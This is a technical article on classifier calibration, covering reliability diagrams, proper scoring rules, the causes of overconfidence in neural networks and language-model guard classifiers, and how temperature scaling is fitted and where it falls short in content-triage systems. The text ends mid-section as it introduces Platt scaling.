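# Temperature scaling and expected calibration error for neural classifiers in high-stakes triage

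## What does it mean for a classifier's probabilities to be calibrated?

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a classifier gives each of 1,000 posts a 0.8 probability of breaking a platform's rules, it is calibrated at that value if about 800 of the posts break them. Meteorologists developed the idea to judge rain forecasts. It now matters in machine learning because many systems act directly on a classifier's probabilities. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) lists screening, triage, pricing and resource allocation among these uses.

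Triage means sorting incoming cases by what should happen to them next. Hospitals do it with patients, banks with transactions, and online platforms with posts and with the prompts that users send to language models. In automated triage, a classifier, usually a neural network, scores every item, and the system then allows the item, sends it to a person for review, or blocks it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives a medical example, in which a diagnosis network should pass control to human doctors when its confidence is low.

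Suppose that 1% of the items reaching a platform are truly harmful, a share called the prevalence. The platform assigns a loss of 20 units to a harmful item that gets through, 10 to a benign item wrongly blocked, and 1 to a review. The harm probability is the classifier's stated probability that an item belongs to the class to be stopped or escalated. The policy with the lowest expected loss is to allow items whose harm probability is below 0.05, block those above 0.90 and review everything in between. These thresholds work as intended only if the stated probabilities are roughly right. If items scored 0.03 turn out to be harmful 10% of the time, the system allows items that it should have sent to a reviewer.

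### Logits, harm probability and confidence

A neural network does not output a probability directly. Its last layer produces a raw number, the logit z, and the sigmoid function converts that number into a value between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), or equivalently z = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

The second form shows that the logit is the log-odds of the harmful class. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and the thresholds 0.05 and 0.90 correspond to logits of about −2.94 and 2.20. A network with more than two classes outputs one logit per class. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so the class probabilities add to 1. With two classes, the softmax probability of a class equals the sigmoid of its logit minus the other class's logit.

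Harm probability differs from confidence, which is the probability that the classifier gives to the class it predicts. Items with harm probabilities of 0.02 and 0.98 both have confidence 0.98. The classifier predicts "benign" only for the first, and the system should treat the two in opposite ways. High confidence also does not guarantee an automatic decision. At a harm probability of 0.08, the classifier predicts "benign" with confidence 0.92, but the item goes to review because 0.08 is above the lower threshold. Much of the research on neural networks is about confidence, whereas this kind of triage rule uses harm probability.

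### The definition, and how to check it

Write X for an item, p(X) for its harm probability, and Y = 1 if the item is harmful. The classifier is calibrated if

P( Y = 1 | p(X) = s ) = s for every score s that it produces.

A classifier is calibrated if, among all items with score s, the fraction that is harmful equals s. The average score must therefore equal the prevalence, here 0.01. The converse is false, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out, because a classifier can get the average right while scoring some items too high and others too low.

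Guo and colleagues define calibration for confidence instead. Under their definition, 80% of predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Even with only two classes, confidence can be calibrated when the scores are not, although *Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), treats the various definitions as equivalent in that case. Suppose 1,000 items are scored 0.04 and 80 of them are harmful, while another 1,000 are scored 0.96 and all of them are harmful. All 2,000 predictions have confidence 0.96, and 1,920 of them (96%) are correct, so the confidence is perfectly calibrated. But the items scored 0.04 are harmful twice as often as their score indicates, and at a true rate of 0.08 they belong in review.

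Checking calibration requires labelled items that were not used in training. Practitioners commonly split these into a calibration set, used to fit a correction to the scores, and a test set, used to measure how well calibrated the corrected scores are. Measuring on the calibration set makes the corrected scores look better calibrated than they are.

Calibration is usually shown with a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against stated probability. A neural network's scores can take any value, so few items share exactly the same score. The analyst groups items with similar scores into bins, often ten of equal width, and plots the share of positives in each bin against the bin's average score. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling noise. A point above the diagonal means the event happens more often than stated, and a point below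 means it happens less often.

Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate this with 123 rain forecasts that Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so that point is above the diagonal. Rain followed 7 (23%) of the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29%, slightly below the middle of the bin. Most of the higher forecasts were about ten percentage points too low.

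When observed harm frequency is plotted against predicted harm probability, an overconfident classifier has points above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, because its scores are too close to 0 and 1. An underconfident classifier shows the reverse. Guo and colleagues instead plot accuracy against confidence, where an overconfident classifier's points fall below the diagonal.

Guo and colleagues note that these plots do not show how many items each bin holds, so many analysts print a histogram of the scores underneath. The plots can also change with the choice of bins. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three drastically different pictures. They propose letting an algorithm choose the bins, under the constraint that the estimated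 frequency never falls as the score rises. They also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster's curve would stray by chance. Ten equal-width bins would be a poor choice for the triage example because the first bin, from 0 to 0.1, mixes items on both sides of the 0.05 threshold and, at 1% prevalence, is likely to hold nearly all the traffic.

### Calibration is not ranking

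A classifier also ranks items from least to most suspicious. The ranking depends only on which items score higher than others, not on how large the scores are. A classifier can therefore rank items very well and still be very badly calibrated, or the reverse.

A classifier that gives every item a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated at 1% prevalence, because 1% of the items with that score are harmful. But its scores can't distinguish harmful items from harmless ones. Every score is below the 0.05 threshold, so the system allows all 10,000 items, including the 100 harmful ones, for a total loss of 2,000 units. Given the losses assigned to each outcome, someone who knew only the prevalence could do no better.

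Consider a classifier that gives all 100 harmful items a score of 0.04 and all 9,900 benign ones a score of 0.001. It ranks every harmful item above every benign one, but 0.04 is still below the threshold, so it also allows everything and incurs the same loss of 2,000 units. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 would separate the two groups without error, as would a correction that maps 0.04 to 1 and 0.001 to 0. No adjustment of thresholds or scores can do this for the constant classifier, because its output contains no information about which items are harmful.

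Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that any correction that never reverses the order of two scores leaves the ROC curve unchanged, apart from the treatment of ties. The ROC curve plots the share of harmful items caught against the share of benign items flagged as the threshold moves. It is a standard measure of ranking quality, and we therefore cannot use it to tell whether the probabilities are calibrated.

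### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score rewards both virtues with a single number. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that existing scoring systems gave forecasters at the U.S. Weather Bureau a reason to "hedge", that is, to forecast something other than what they believed in order to score better. He proposed averaging the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. In the common modern form for two classes, the score of one prediction is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of one class and y is 1 if that class occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Brier's own version adds up the squared differences for both classes, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern score.

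To see why hedging fails, suppose the real chance of harm is q and the forecaster states p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero exactly when p = q. A rule is called proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other statement does equally well. The plain distance |p − y| is not proper. With q = 0.3, always stating 0.3 gives an average penalty of 0.42, while always stating 0 gives only 0.30. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that classification error, the share of wrong predictions, is proper but not strictly proper. It depends only on which side of 0.5 each probability falls, so accuracy can be high even when the probabilities are far off.

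The other widely used strictly proper scoring rule is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. It is the usual training loss for neural networks, where it is called cross-entropy. It differs from the Brier score mainly in penalizing confident errors more heavily. A harmful item given a harm probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the NLL total before averaging, and this penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, while the Brier penalty for a single item never exceeds 1.

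A proper score splits into a part for calibration and a part for telling items apart. Let S be an item's score and C the observed frequency of harm among all items with that same score. For the Brier score,

average of (S − Y)² = average of (S − C)² + average of C(1 − C).

The first term is the calibration loss. The second, the refinement loss, is small when the scores sort items into groups that are almost all harmful or almost all benign. Applied to the two classifiers above, the split looks like this:

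| Classifier | Calibration loss | Refinement loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant score of 0.01 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Perfect ranking, scores of 0.04 and 0.001 | 0.0092 | 0 | 0.0092 |

The two classifiers' Brier scores are nearly equal, although recalibration would fix one classifier and cannot fix the other. Both scores are also small because prevalence is low. A Brier score for a rare class means little until it is compared with the score of a constant forecast.

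Charpentier and Fernandes Machado divide the refinement loss into two parts. The first arises when the classifier gives the same score to items that its input could have distinguished, and the second is uncertainty that the input cannot resolve. Adjusting the scores after training can reduce only the calibration loss. Reducing the other two parts requires a better model or better data.

### From weather forecasts to classifiers

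Brier compared forecast with observed frequencies in 85 rain forecasts, and remarked that even a good match does not show how useful the forecasts are, since one also needs to know how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1. In 1963 Sanders split the Brier score into the two parts described above. In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) proved that such a split exists for every strictly proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events. They also made the second part precise by defining one calibrated forecaster as at least as refined as another if adding random noise to the first one's forecasts can reproduce the statistical behaviour of the second one's. The least refined calibrated forecaster always states the long-run rate of rain, and the most refined always states 0 or 1 and is always right.

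Cox's 1958 work is the closest to current practice with neural networks. He tested probabilities for yes-or-no outcomes by finding the single factor β that, when multiplied by all the log-odds, best fit what happened. Calibrated probabilities should give β = 1. A value below 1 indicates what is now called overconfidence, or in Cox's words, that the "probabilities vary too much" (quoted in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro, 2026). Mattei and Loureiro regard this test as apparently the first use of temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number T, so β = 1/T.

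In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), A. P. Dawid proved that a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability and learns the outcomes as they come in must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, however bad the record so far. Dawid considered this a problem for the theory of rational belief. It is also a good reason to judge calibration by outcomes rather than by the forecaster's own opinion.

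### One item and the group it belongs to

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. Silva Filho and colleagues quote the UK's Met Office, which explains that a forecast of an 80% chance of rain is not wrong if the day stays dry. It should rain on about 80% of the days that get this forecast. Similarly, a post with a harm probability of 0.80 either breaks the rules or does not, and its label alone cannot show whether the probability was right. Dawid argued that one need not even assume that a single day has a "true" probability of rain.

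For estimating a triage system's running costs, the group frequency is often enough, because costs add up over many items. It is weaker evidence about the particular item a reviewer is looking at. Suppose the score is calibrated, so that 4% of items scored 0.04 are harmful. Half of these items might be posts in a widely used language with a harm rate of 1%, and the other half posts in a rarer language with a rate of 7%. The system allows them all, although the posts in the rarer language should go to review. The reliability diagram would not reveal the difference, because both groups have the same score and the diagram shows only their average harm rate. Dawid similarly noted that when forecasters correct their probabilities after seeing their own record, the corrected forecasts may match the frequencies overall but not on a subset of days chosen in advance.

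## Why are neural classifiers overconfident?

Engineers usually train neural classifiers by minimizing negative log-likelihood (NLL), a proper scoring rule. As Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, such a rule guarantees calibration only with unlimited data. In practice, the training set is finite, and a large network can fit every label in it.

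### How training inflates the logits

A harmful training item with logit z adds ln(1 + e^(−z)) to the loss. This term keeps falling as z grows and never reaches zero, so raising the logit lowers the loss even when the predicted harm probability is already 0.99. For benign items, lowering the logit has the same effect. Once every training item is on the correct side of zero, doubling the last layer's weights doubles all the logits, which lowers the loss on every item without changing any predicted class.

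New items are different, because some of them are on the wrong side. Suppose for simplicity that all logits have the same size, and that their sign is correct for all training items and for 95% of new items:

| Size of every logit | Confidence | NLL on training items | NLL on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.363 |
| 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.199 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.302 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.500 |

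Accuracy on new items is 95% in every row. NLL on new items is lowest when confidence is also 0.95, but the training loss keeps falling as confidence rises well above that. The network is overconfident only on new items, because all of its predictions on the training items are correct and its extreme confidence there is justified.

In triage, inflated logits cause the system to skip needed reviews. An item with a true harm probability of 0.12 has a logit of about −2 and should be reviewed. If the network outputs −4 instead, the predicted probability is 0.018 and the system allows the item, with an expected loss of 2.4 units compared with 1 for a review.

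### The experiments of 2017

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana reported in 2005 that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues later found that this was not true of newer networks. They compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy.

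They then varied the networks' design and measured the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions. ECE grew substantially as they added layers to a ResNet, and also as they widened the layers of a 14-layer ResNet. This fits the mechanism above. Suppose 80 of 100 similar training posts are harmful. A small network that cannot tell them apart does best by scoring them all 0.8, while a large one can memorize each label and score each post near 0 or 1.

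Guo and colleagues found that batch normalization, which keeps the distribution of signals inside a network stable during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. When they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in a 110-layer ResNet, calibration kept improving well after accuracy peaked. Networks of that period used little weight decay, and the best ImageNet models of 2015 used a tenth as much as their predecessors.

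In one training run on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues cut the learning rate at epoch 250, and test error and test negative log-likelihood (NLL) both dropped immediately. Over the following epochs, test error fell from 29% to 27%, but test NLL got worse again. The network was overfitting in a way that made its probabilities less accurate without making its predicted classes worse.

Guo and colleagues write that they "cannot claim causality", and they found it difficult to say how batch normalization affects the final predictions. Each of these comparisons also covers only a few networks on one image dataset.

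In *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025), Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues explain why the two measures diverge. They split the loss on held-out items into calibration loss and refinement loss at every epoch of training. The two losses reached their minimums at different times, both in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and in a mathematical analysis of logistic regression. Stopping when total NLL is lowest is therefore a compromise that minimizes neither loss. They recommend stopping when refinement loss is lowest and correcting calibration afterwards. On this account, if the rise in NLL in the 2017 run came from calibration loss, it was not necessarily a bad sign.

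### Newer image classifiers

Image classifiers have not consistently become more overconfident as they have grown larger and more accurate since 2017. Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that several recent families were more accurate and better calibrated than older networks. These included Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, which do not use the convolutions of earlier image networks. Within most families, larger models had somewhat higher calibration error but were also more accurate. When the test images differed from the training images, larger models were better calibrated.

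The amount of pretraining data did not explain the differences in calibration. For one ResNet-based model, ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with either 1.3 million or 300 million pretraining images. Longer pretraining did make models more accurate and worse calibrated, as the mechanism predicts. Minderer and colleagues speculate that architecture matters most.

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three newer models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, and found all of them underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was more accurate than a Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but worse calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038). The newer models differ from the older ones in architecture, pretraining and regularization at once, so the comparison can't identify the cause of the underconfidence.

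Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be an advantage in medicine, where caution is often preferable. In the triage example, however, underconfidence would raise costs. An item with a true harm probability of 0.01 has a logit of about −4.6. If the network halves that logit, the predicted probability rises to 0.09 and the item goes to review. Review costs 1 unit, while allowing the item would cost only 0.2 units on average. With 1% prevalence, such underconfidence could send most of the traffic to human reviewers.

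They tested four medical image datasets, which are closer to triage data than ImageNet is because such datasets are small and unbalanced and often have only two classes. On all four, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation. Minderer and colleagues had found the non-convolutional families best calibrated on ImageNet, so a ranking of architectures from one kind of data may not hold for another.

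### What theory predicts

Even simple models can be overconfident. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved that logistic regression is overconfident even when its assumptions about the data are correct and there are far more training items than parameters. Roughly, errors in the estimated weights spread the logits out more than the real differences between items justify. Bai, Mei and colleagues also constructed a case with a different activation function and loss in which the classifier is underconfident at some probabilities.

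Miscalibration does not always rise steadily with model size. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) analyses a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer, a setting where calibration can be calculated exactly. With almost no regularization, the classifier was most overconfident at the interpolation threshold, the size at which it can only just fit every training label. At that size, items it gave a 0.75 probability of being positive were positive half the time. Adding parameters beyond the threshold improved calibration.

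Regularization strength also mattered. When Clarté and colleagues chose it to minimize classification error, the classifier was consistently overconfident. Choosing it to minimize NLL on new data improved calibration, and the classifier went from overconfident to underconfident as it grew. Their model assumes Gaussian inputs and leaves out feature learning, which is much of what deep networks do, so the results show what can happen but don't predict how a given network will behave. Mattei and Loureiro cite these results when they describe overfitting as only part of the explanation for overconfidence.

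### Networks that are underconfident

Graph neural networks, by contrast, are usually underconfident. They classify the nodes of a network, such as research papers linked by citations, using information from neighbouring nodes. Wang, Liu and colleagues reported this underconfidence in *Be Confident!* (2021). *What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* (2022) confirmed the tendency on a range of graph datasets, except one, a network of physics authors.

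Weight decay appears to be one cause of underconfidence in graph neural networks. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* that reducing weight decay in the last layer alleviates the problem. This agrees with the 2017 experiments, in which less weight decay went with more extreme probabilities. The same classifier can also be overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. In *Interpretable structural temperature scaling*, Huang (2026) applied a single temperature to a whole graph and found that both errors remained, in different groups of nodes.

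### Reading a probability from answer tokens

Many newer moderation systems use a guard model, a classifier that judges whether a prompt or response is unsafe and is usually a tuned language model. A language model outputs a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or part of one. It has no separate output for harm. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, obtain one by taking the logits of the two answer tokens and applying the softmax to those alone:

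harm probability = e^(z_unsafe) / ( e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe) ).

The difference z_unsafe − z_safe thus plays the part of the single logit z in an ordinary binary classifier.

The calculation discards the probability the model gave to all other tokens. If "unsafe" had a probability of 0.06 and "safe" 0.02, the harm probability would be 0.75, even though the model gave 92% of its probability to other tokens. The result also depends on the wording of the instructions and labels, and some guard models use "yes" and "no" as labels while others use "harmful" and "unharmful".

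Part of a guard model's score reflects the label words themselves, not the content under review. Liu and colleagues gave guard models a prompt containing only a space, and the probability of "safe" ranged from 29.4% for one model to 99.5% for another. When they replaced the space with the word "unsafe", Llama Guard's probability of "safe" fell from 75.5% to 18.2%.

### Language models before and after fine-tuning

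Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token by minimizing NLL on text. Base models, which have had only this training, are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where one token is the whole answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues extended the test to open questions in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters.

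Pretrained language models may be calibrated because miscalibration would increase their negative log-likelihood (NLL). If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, lowering that confidence would reduce its NLL. Pretraining should find this easy improvement, provided the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. Part of this argument is proved and part is conjecture. It also assumes that the loss on unseen questions is close to a local minimum, which is not true when an image classifier memorizes its training set.

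Fine-tuning a base model to follow instructions often makes it overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one seven-billion-parameter model. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers, both trained with negative log-likelihood, were better calibrated than a version further trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The overconfidence therefore comes more from the choice of loss than from fine-tuning itself.

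Reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident. In the common form with verifiable rewards, the model receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. If the model outputs A with probability a and B otherwise, its average reward is 0.6a + 0.4(1 − a), which is highest at a = 1, whereas NLL is lowest at a = 0.6. The reward therefore favours complete certainty in an answer that is wrong 40% of the time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that such training can concentrate most of the probability on single outputs.

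Changing the reward can prevent reinforcement learning from worsening calibration. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence with each answer and added a proper scoring rule to the reward. They proved that the best policy under this reward is accurate and calibrated, and in their experiments calibration improved where ordinary reinforcement learning had made it worse. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the updates that raise accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error, and they train the two separately. The two results are compatible, since a reward can have the right optimum and still be hard to optimize. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes some rewards that favour overconfidence and others that favour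 underconfidence, and in its experiments the models tended to become overconfident or underconfident accordingly.

### The effect of reasoning before the answer

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this changes what the answer's probability measures. *CALIBER* (2026) separates confidence before reasoning, which estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, from confidence after reasoning, which estimates how likely its answer is to be correct. The reasoning often settles the answer before the model writes it, so the answer token can have a probability near 1 even if the reasoning went wrong.

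*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) measured how reasoning affects calibration in models that answer questions about images. When confidence was the probability of the answer, reasoning worsened calibration in the large majority of settings, in one case raising ECE from 0.047 to 0.200. But when confidence was the agreement among several sampled answers, which captures disagreement that a single chain of reasoning doesn't show, reasoning improved calibration in all 16 comparisons.

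Agreement among a model's sampled answers can be a poorly calibrated measure of confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident, because the most common answer was nearly always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on harder ones.

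Longer reasoning does not reliably reduce overconfidence. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice!*, asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health, and found that larger reasoning budgets made the models more overconfident. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports the same pattern, especially on tasks where deeper reasoning did not raise accuracy. Most of this evidence comes from question answering and mathematics. If a guard model writes a rationale before its verdict, these results are a reason to check its calibration in that format rather than rely on measurements of direct answers.

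### How general is overconfidence?

Overconfidence is common in neural networks but not universal. The image classifiers of 2017 were generally overconfident, as are many language models after reinforcement learning, and Liu and colleagues found the same of guard models. But most graph networks and some recent image classifiers are underconfident, and base language models are well calibrated on direct answers. Neither a network's size nor its accuracy is enough to predict whether it will be overconfident or underconfident. An operator has to measure this on labelled items from the system's own traffic, using the same prompt and answer format as in deployment, because a correction that assumes overconfidence would make an underconfident classifier's calibration worse.

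## How does temperature scaling correct overconfidence?

Temperature scaling divides all the logits of a trained network by a single positive number, the temperature T, before converting them into probabilities. With several classes, the corrected probabilities are

softmax( z / T ),

where z is the list of logits, one per class. With a single logit z, the corrected harm probability is

sigmoid( z / T ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

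At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. A temperature above 1 shrinks the logits and makes the probabilities less extreme, while a temperature below 1 does the opposite. For example, if a network with three classes outputs logits of 4, 2 and 0, its probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 at T = 1, and 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 at T = 2. All three approach 1/3 as T grows, and the top class's probability approaches 1 as T approaches 0.

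Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising T always increases the entropy of a classifier's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. They also describe temperature scaling as the smallest change that reaches a given entropy. Among all distributions with that entropy, the scaled one is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Because a logit is a log-odds, dividing it by T raises the odds to the power 1/T. At T = 2, the corrected odds are the square root of the original odds. For example, a harm probability of 0.982 means odds of about 55 to 1. The square root is 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.881. An operator who receives only probabilities from a vendor can therefore apply the correction without seeing the logits. Rounding can prevent this, since a score stored as exactly 1 has infinite odds.

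Temperature scaling uses the same formula as the temperature setting for text generation. Users choose the generation setting by hand to make text more or less varied, whereas calibration needs a value fitted to labelled data. In a guard model, the calibration temperature divides z_unsafe − z_safe, the difference between the logits of the two answer tokens. Raising the sampling temperature instead would also change any rationale that the model writes before its verdict. A higher sampling temperature does not reliably make text more random, either. Mattei and Loureiro constructed a two-token example in which raising it lowered the entropy of the complete text over part of the range.

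### How to fit the temperature

An engineer freezes the network's weights, runs the network once over the calibration set, and stores the logits with the true labels. The engineer then searches for the T that gives the lowest NLL on those logits. Guo and colleagues report that the search takes a fraction of a second.

Temperature scaling fits a single parameter, T, by minimizing the training loss on held-out items. Minimizing this loss during training made the network overconfident, but on held-out items the network makes confident mistakes, which push T up and so lower its confidence. A single parameter also has little room to overfit.

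The search is easiest over β = 1/T. For a binary classifier, let m be the size of an item's logit, with a plus sign if the network classified the item correctly and a minus sign if it did not. The item's loss is

ln(1 + e^(−βm)).

As β rises, the loss falls for a correctly classified item and rises for a misclassified one, eventually in proportion to β. Each item's loss is convex in β because its second derivative, m²p(1 − p), where p is the item's scaled confidence, is never negative. The total loss is therefore also convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one. Mattei and Loureiro prove convexity for any number of classes, and show that the minimum is unique if the network misclassifies at least one calibration item.

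The loss has a single minimum as a function of T, but it is not convex because it flattens out at high temperatures. Many implementations search over T anyway, using a general-purpose optimizer whose step sizes may be poorly suited to the problem. In their work on early stopping, Berta and colleagues instead search over β = 1/T by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval containing the point where the slope is zero.

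A poor implementation can cancel the benefit. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, found a convergence problem in the original code by Guo and colleagues. That code raised negative log-likelihood on test data by an average of 0.0043 over 2,184 two-class experiments, while a reliable solver for the same one-parameter problem lowered it by 0.0142. Guo and colleagues have since fixed the code.

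At the best β, the slope of the loss is zero. For a binary classifier this means that

average of |z| × (confidence − correct) = 0,

where "correct" is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The fitted temperature thus makes confidence match accuracy on average over the calibration set, with larger logits carrying more weight. Mattei and Loureiro give the general version. At the best temperature, the NLL on the real labels equals the average NLL on labels drawn at random from the scaled probabilities. If the network is overconfident, the NLL on the real labels is the larger of the two until scaling brings them together.

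In *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) drop the weights and choose the T at which average confidence equals accuracy. They compared the two rules on eight combinations of image classifier and dataset. The temperatures were usually close, for example 1.42 and 1.43 for a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The furthest apart were 2.14 and 2.28, and the resulting ECE never differed by more than half a percentage point. They also constructed artificial data on which their rule was clearly better, so the two rules may not agree on other kinds of data.

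### A worked example

Suppose that a calibration set holds 1,000 items, half with a logit of +4 and half with a logit of −4. The network classifies 880 of them correctly, and the 120 mistakes fall evenly on the two halves. Its confidence is 0.982 on every item, but its accuracy is only 0.88. The NLL at several temperatures is as follows:

| T | Scaled logits | Confidence | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
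| 1 | ±4 | 0.982 | 0.498 |
| 1.5 | ±2.67 | 0.935 | 0.387 |
| 2 | ±2 | 0.881 | 0.367 |
| 3 | ±1.33 | 0.791 | 0.394 |
| 4 | ±1 | 0.731 | 0.433 |

The average NLL is lowest when sigmoid(4/T) = 0.88, which gives 4/T = ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99, so T is about 2. At T = 1, labels sampled from the model's predicted probabilities would give an average NLL of 0.090, while the real labels give 0.498. At T = 2, both are 0.367.

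After the correction, the triage system sends all of these items to review. It previously blocked those with a logit of +4 because their harm probability of 0.982 was above the 0.90 threshold, but their corrected probability is only 0.881. It previously allowed those with a logit of −4, whose harm probability rises from 0.018 to 0.119.

Before the correction, the system allowed 500 items, 60 of them harmful, at a loss of 1,200 units. It blocked the other 500, 60 of them benign, at a loss of 600. Reviewing all 1,000 items reduces the total loss from 1,800 units to 1,000.

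The saving depends on having enough reviewers. A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, which lies between the two thresholds, so it can only add items to the review queue. Setting T = 2 has the same effect as keeping the original scores and moving the thresholds from 0.05 and 0.90 to 0.0028 and 0.988. Half the items in this calibration set are harmful, so on a platform where only 1% are, the scores would also need to be corrected for the difference in prevalence.

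The fitted temperature is an estimate. With 1,000 items, a margin of two standard errors gives a range of 0.859 to 0.901 for the true accuracy, and a corresponding range of about 2.2 to 1.8 for the right temperature. At 1.8, items with a logit of +4 would score just above 0.90 and the system would block them again. With only 100 items, the temperature range widens to about 1.4 to 2.7.

### What a single temperature cannot change

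Dividing all logits by the same positive temperature does not change which one is largest, so every item's predicted class stays the same, and so does accuracy. In the binary case, a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 and the items keep their order. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) notes that binary temperature scaling therefore preserves the refinement loss. With more than two classes, the ranking of items by one class's probability can change.

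A single temperature also cannot correct a bias towards one class. Suppose the mistakes in the worked example fall unevenly, so that 400 of the 500 items with a logit of +4 are harmful, and 20 of the 500 with a logit of −4. The network is still right on 880 items, so T is still about 2 and the scores are still 0.881 and 0.119, but the real harm rates are 0.80 and 0.04. The average score is 0.50, although only 42% of the items are harmful. No temperature can change that average, because the two groups are the same size and their scores always add up to 1.

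In this case, scaling makes the decision worse for items with a logit of −4. At their harm rate of 4%, the average loss is 0.8 units for allowing an item and 1 unit for reviewing it. The uncorrected system rightly allowed these items, but the corrected one reviews them all.

Temperature scaling works perfectly if the network's only fault is that it has multiplied well-calibrated logits by a constant. Berta and colleagues' early-stopping paper proves a related result for a simple linear classifier. If two classes are equally common and their inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread, centred symmetrically around zero, some temperature removes all the calibration error. They note that the correction also needs an intercept when the data are imbalanced or off-centre. This applies to most triage systems, because harmful items are rare.

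### When the calibration set contains no errors

If the network classifies every calibration item correctly, raising its confidence always lowers the NLL. The best β is then infinite and T goes to zero. Every score becomes 0 or 1, and the system allows or blocks everything without review.

A classifier that is right on 99% of items has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on a calibration set of 100 items. Mattei and Loureiro point out that a perfect record could also mean that the input fully determines the label, in which case full confidence would be justified. They consider it more realistic that the calibration set is too small.

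One suggested remedy is to require the temperature T to be at least 1, so that scaling can never make the network more confident. This is safe for an overconfident network, but it prevents scaling from correcting an underconfident one.

Another remedy is smoothing. In their early-stopping work, Berta and colleagues mix the scaled probabilities with a uniform distribution:

corrected probability = N/(N + 1) × scaled probability + 1/(N + 1) × 1/K,

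where N is the size of the calibration set and K is the number of classes. This keeps the NLL finite but does little for triage. With 100 error-free calibration items and two classes, the scores end up near 0.005 and 0.995 instead of 0 and 1, and the system still sends nothing to review. Smoothing alone would keep scores at or above the 0.05 threshold only with nine calibration items or fewer. A larger calibration set, with enough mistakes to estimate the error rate, is the better solution.

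### Platt scaling

Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, adds an intercept to the binary correction:

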